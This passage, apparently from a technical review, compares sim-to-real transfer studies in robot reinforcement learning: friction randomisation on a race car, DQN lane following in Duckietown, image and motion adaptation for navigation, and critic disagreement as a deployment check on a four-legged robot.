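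Czechmanowski and colleagues also applied domain randomisation, multiplying the normal friction in each training episode by a new random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. They compared σ = 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 over 20 laps each, but do not explicitly say whether these laps were on the physical car. More variation in friction made the laps slower but kept the car closer to the track. Varying all the car's properties, such as its mass and weight distribution, led to slower laps and more time off the track than varying friction alone.

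The policy had no memory, so it could not work out how slippery the track was and had to use one driving style for every level of friction it might meet. A style that is safe on a slippery track is too slow on a grippy one, so the team chose σ = 0.02 as a compromise. Randomising friction protects against a wrong friction value, but it reduces performance more as the range widens. The team still needed an accurate model of the car.

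### Small robots in a model town

At lower speeds, a robot can tolerate a much rougher match between simulation and reality. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World*, Almási, Moni and Gyires-Tóth (2020) trained a DQN to follow a lane in Duckietown, a model town for small robots. The robot has one camera and can go left, right or straight on. Before each image reaches the network, a program crops out everything above the horizon and picks out the yellow and white lane markings. The network receives five of these processed images at a time.

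The robot completed a lap of the physical track from 48 of 50 random starting positions. It succeeded from 38 of 50 in the simulated copy of that track, and from 49 and 41 on two other simulated maps. The physical track may not be easier than its simulated copy, because the starting positions differed and some were harder than others. With 48 successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate on the physical track could be anywhere from about 86% to over 99%.

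The physical robot succeeded even though it received only about 700 commands per lap, compared with 2,500 in the simulator, and each arrived after a variable delay. It needed more turning commands to stay in its lane. Almási and colleagues also changed the lighting and the robot's speed and reported similar performance, but gave no figures.

The result shows that DQN can produce a policy that works on a physical robot despite being fully exposed to maximisation bias. The Q-values could still have been inaccurate, since the robot only needs to rank three actions correctly to follow a lane.

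The image processing probably explains much of this success. The Breakout DQN received whole images and failed when they became brighter, while the Duckietown DQN received little more than the lane markings. *A Platform-Agnostic Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Li and Okhrin, 2023) goes further in separating image processing from driving. One program works out the car's position and angle in the lane, and a separate policy with memory uses those numbers to drive. Moving to a new simulator or a physical car requires adjusting only the first program.

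Li and Okhrin tested three physical cars for 180 seconds at a time on both lanes of a circular track. A person had to return a car to the road only once in all the runs. The policy drove up to 65% faster than a conventional controller that used the same position data. Li and Okhrin measured how far the cars strayed from the lane centre using the cars' own perception program. If that program had a constant offset of 5 centimetres, a car could drive 5 centimetres off centre with a recorded error of zero.

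### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

A team can also leave the policy unchanged and alter its observations. Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021), in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, planned to do this for a wheeled robot in their laboratory. Because of COVID-19 restrictions, they instead tested it in a simulated copy of the laboratory with added noise, so their results are about transfer between two simulated settings.

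The method uses two networks. One translates noisy camera images into images that resemble those from clean training. The other learns how the robot's actual movements differ from the simulated ones, and the team fine-tunes the policy in a simulator that includes this correction. Both networks learned from 5,000 samples of experience in the target laboratory.

The table shows success rates across three types of camera noise and three types of motor noise. The robot always knew its exact position.

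| Noise in the test | No adaptation | Image translation only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 80–100% |
| Camera | 7–11% | 68–100% | 70–97% |
| Motors | 71–93% | 79–95% | 97–100% |
| Camera and motors | 8–32% | 63–78% | 99–100% |

For two of the three types of camera noise, image translation raised the success rate from about 10% to 100% without changing the policy's network weights. Value errors during training therefore cannot explain these failures. The policy could already find its way around the laboratory, but it responded badly to images unlike those in its training.

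The network that corrects movement minimises squared error, so it learns the average movement for each command. It can reproduce a turn that always falls short, but not the random variation between turns. Since the corrected simulator led to near-perfect success with noisy motors, much of the damage may have come from the constant part of the motor error, though the extra training could also have helped.

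Adapting to noise can make a robot perform worse when the noise is absent. With both parts, the success rates of two of the three versions fell to 80% and 85% in the clean laboratory. Truong and colleagues suspect that these robots got stuck against obstacles, where noisy motors would have shaken them free.

The main attraction of adapting the policy is that it needs little data. In one setting, direct fine-tuning needed about 585,000 samples to match the adapted policy. The team estimates that a physical robot would take 836 hours to collect that many, compared with 7 hours for 5,000. They also translated some photographs from the physical laboratory, which brought them closer to the simulated images on a standard statistical measure, but they did not run the adapted policy on the physical robot.

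### Critic disagreement as a deployment check

Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, use disagreement among several critics to test whether a policy's training has covered the conditions on a physical robot. If the critics give similar values for experience from the robot, the policy may be deployed. If they disagree too much, training continues in a more widely varied simulator.

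Ordinary critics may agree even in unfamiliar conditions, so the method trains them to disagree there. It uses one set of data from familiar simulated conditions and another from conditions just outside them. With y_i as the bootstrapped target of critic Q_i, each critic minimises

average of (Q_i − y_i)² on familiar data + λ × average of exp( −(Q_i − y_i)² / 2δ² ) on unfamiliar data

The first part draws each critic towards its target. The second part shrinks as the critic moves away from its target, by a distance that depends on δ. The factor λ balances the two parts. Critics with different starting weights can move away in different directions, so their values spread out. The values for unfamiliar data are therefore wrong by design, and their spread signals that the data is unfamiliar.

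Danesh and colleagues applied the check to ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. In the first round, they varied the mass of the simulated robot's body by up to 1 kilogram either way. The policy walked steadily in the simulator. The team then recorded ten runs of the physical robot under an existing safe controller and ran the critics on the data. The critics' disagreement exceeded the threshold, so the team did not deploy the policy.

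They widened the range to 3 kilograms, fine-tuned the policy for 1,000 steps and repeated the check. All the recorded runs now fell below the threshold. They widened the range of ground friction in the same way. The policy then completed every 60-second trial on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo, including with a 3-kilogram load. The motors did not overheat or draw too much current.

The successful trials show that the second policy worked, but not that the check was right to reject the first one. The main experiment includes no physical trial of the first policy, which might have worked equally well. The threshold also changed between the rounds, since the team recalculates it for each new range of familiar conditions. A policy can therefore pass because the critics agree more or because the threshold has risen.

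Simulated tests give some support for the link between disagreement and performance. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the critics' disagreement fell over three rounds of training while returns in the target conditions rose. But longer training could have caused both changes. A stronger test would compare policies with the same amount of training but different levels of disagreement.

As with the disagreement penalty of Soffair and Katz, the critics can agree and still be wrong. The check can detect conditions unlike those the critics were trained on, but not an overestimate that the critics share.

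### Predicted values and physical returns

Measuring such an overestimate requires the robot's actual returns. Let V̂ be the critic's average prediction, and let G_sim and G_robot be the average discounted returns that the policy obtains from similar states in the simulator and on the robot. The total error has two parts:

V̂ − G_robot = (V̂ − G_sim) + (G_sim − G_robot)

The first bracket is the critic's value-estimation error under its training conditions, including any maximisation bias, and the second is the sim-to-real gap. A physical trial that measures only their total does not show how much each contributes.

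The race car shows how large the second part could be. Its reward for each 0.05-second step is the distance it gains along the track, in metres, and its discount factor is 0.99. At a steady pace, a lap time of 5.77 seconds gives a reward of about 0.147 per step and a discounted return of 0.147/0.01, or 14.7. The physical car's lap time of 6.79 seconds gives 12.5. If the policy trained without steering lag drove 5.77-second laps in its simulator, a perfect critic with no maximisation bias would have predicted 14.7, which is 18% more than the physical car obtained.

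This check would take little extra work on such a car, because motion capture already measures the distance gained and 20 laps take about two minutes. Rewards more than 23 seconds ahead contribute less than 1% of the discounted return, so all but the last four laps would supply usable states. The result would be an average over the states the car visits and would not reveal errors in the values of actions the car avoids. Czechmanowski and colleagues report lap times and distance off the track but no critic values. Xu and colleagues and Almási and colleagues also describe what their robots did without comparing it with the predictions.

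### Comparing the remaining gaps

The studies used different measures, so their results do not combine into one estimate of the sim-to-real gap.

| Study | Where the test took place | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Training simulator with faults | Success rate | 94.1% after fine-tuning |
| Xu and colleagues | Physical quadcopter and four-legged robot | Demonstrations | No success rate |
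| Czechmanowski and colleagues | Physical race car | Average lap time | 5.77 s with lag in training, 6.79 s without |
| Tow and colleagues | Webcam view of a game | Average score | 10.7, against 29.4 on simulated degraded images |
| Almási and colleagues | Physical Duckietown robot | Starts that led to a full lap | 48 of 50, against 38 of 50 in the simulated copy |
| Li and Okhrin | Three physical Duckietown cars | Human interventions | 1 |
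| Truong and colleagues | Simulated copy of a laboratory | Success rate with camera and motor noise | 99–100% after adaptation |
| Danesh and colleagues | Physical four-legged robot | Completed trials | All |

Only the webcam and Duckietown DQN studies report the same measure for one policy in simulation and with physical equipment. With physical equipment, performance fell sharply in the webcam study, but the success rate rose in the Duckietown study. Since both used DQN, the difficulty of the task probably matters more than the algorithm. In Breakout, a single missed ball loses a life, whereas a slow robot that drifts in its lane has time to correct itself.

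Published trials may also make transfer look easier than it is. Teams usually choose their best simulated policy for the robot, and a project whose robot keeps crashing is less likely to become a paper. The race-car study is more informative here than most because it includes a policy that failed on the physical car. Running only a few trials can also hide failures, since a robot that fails one trial in five will still complete three in a row about half the time.
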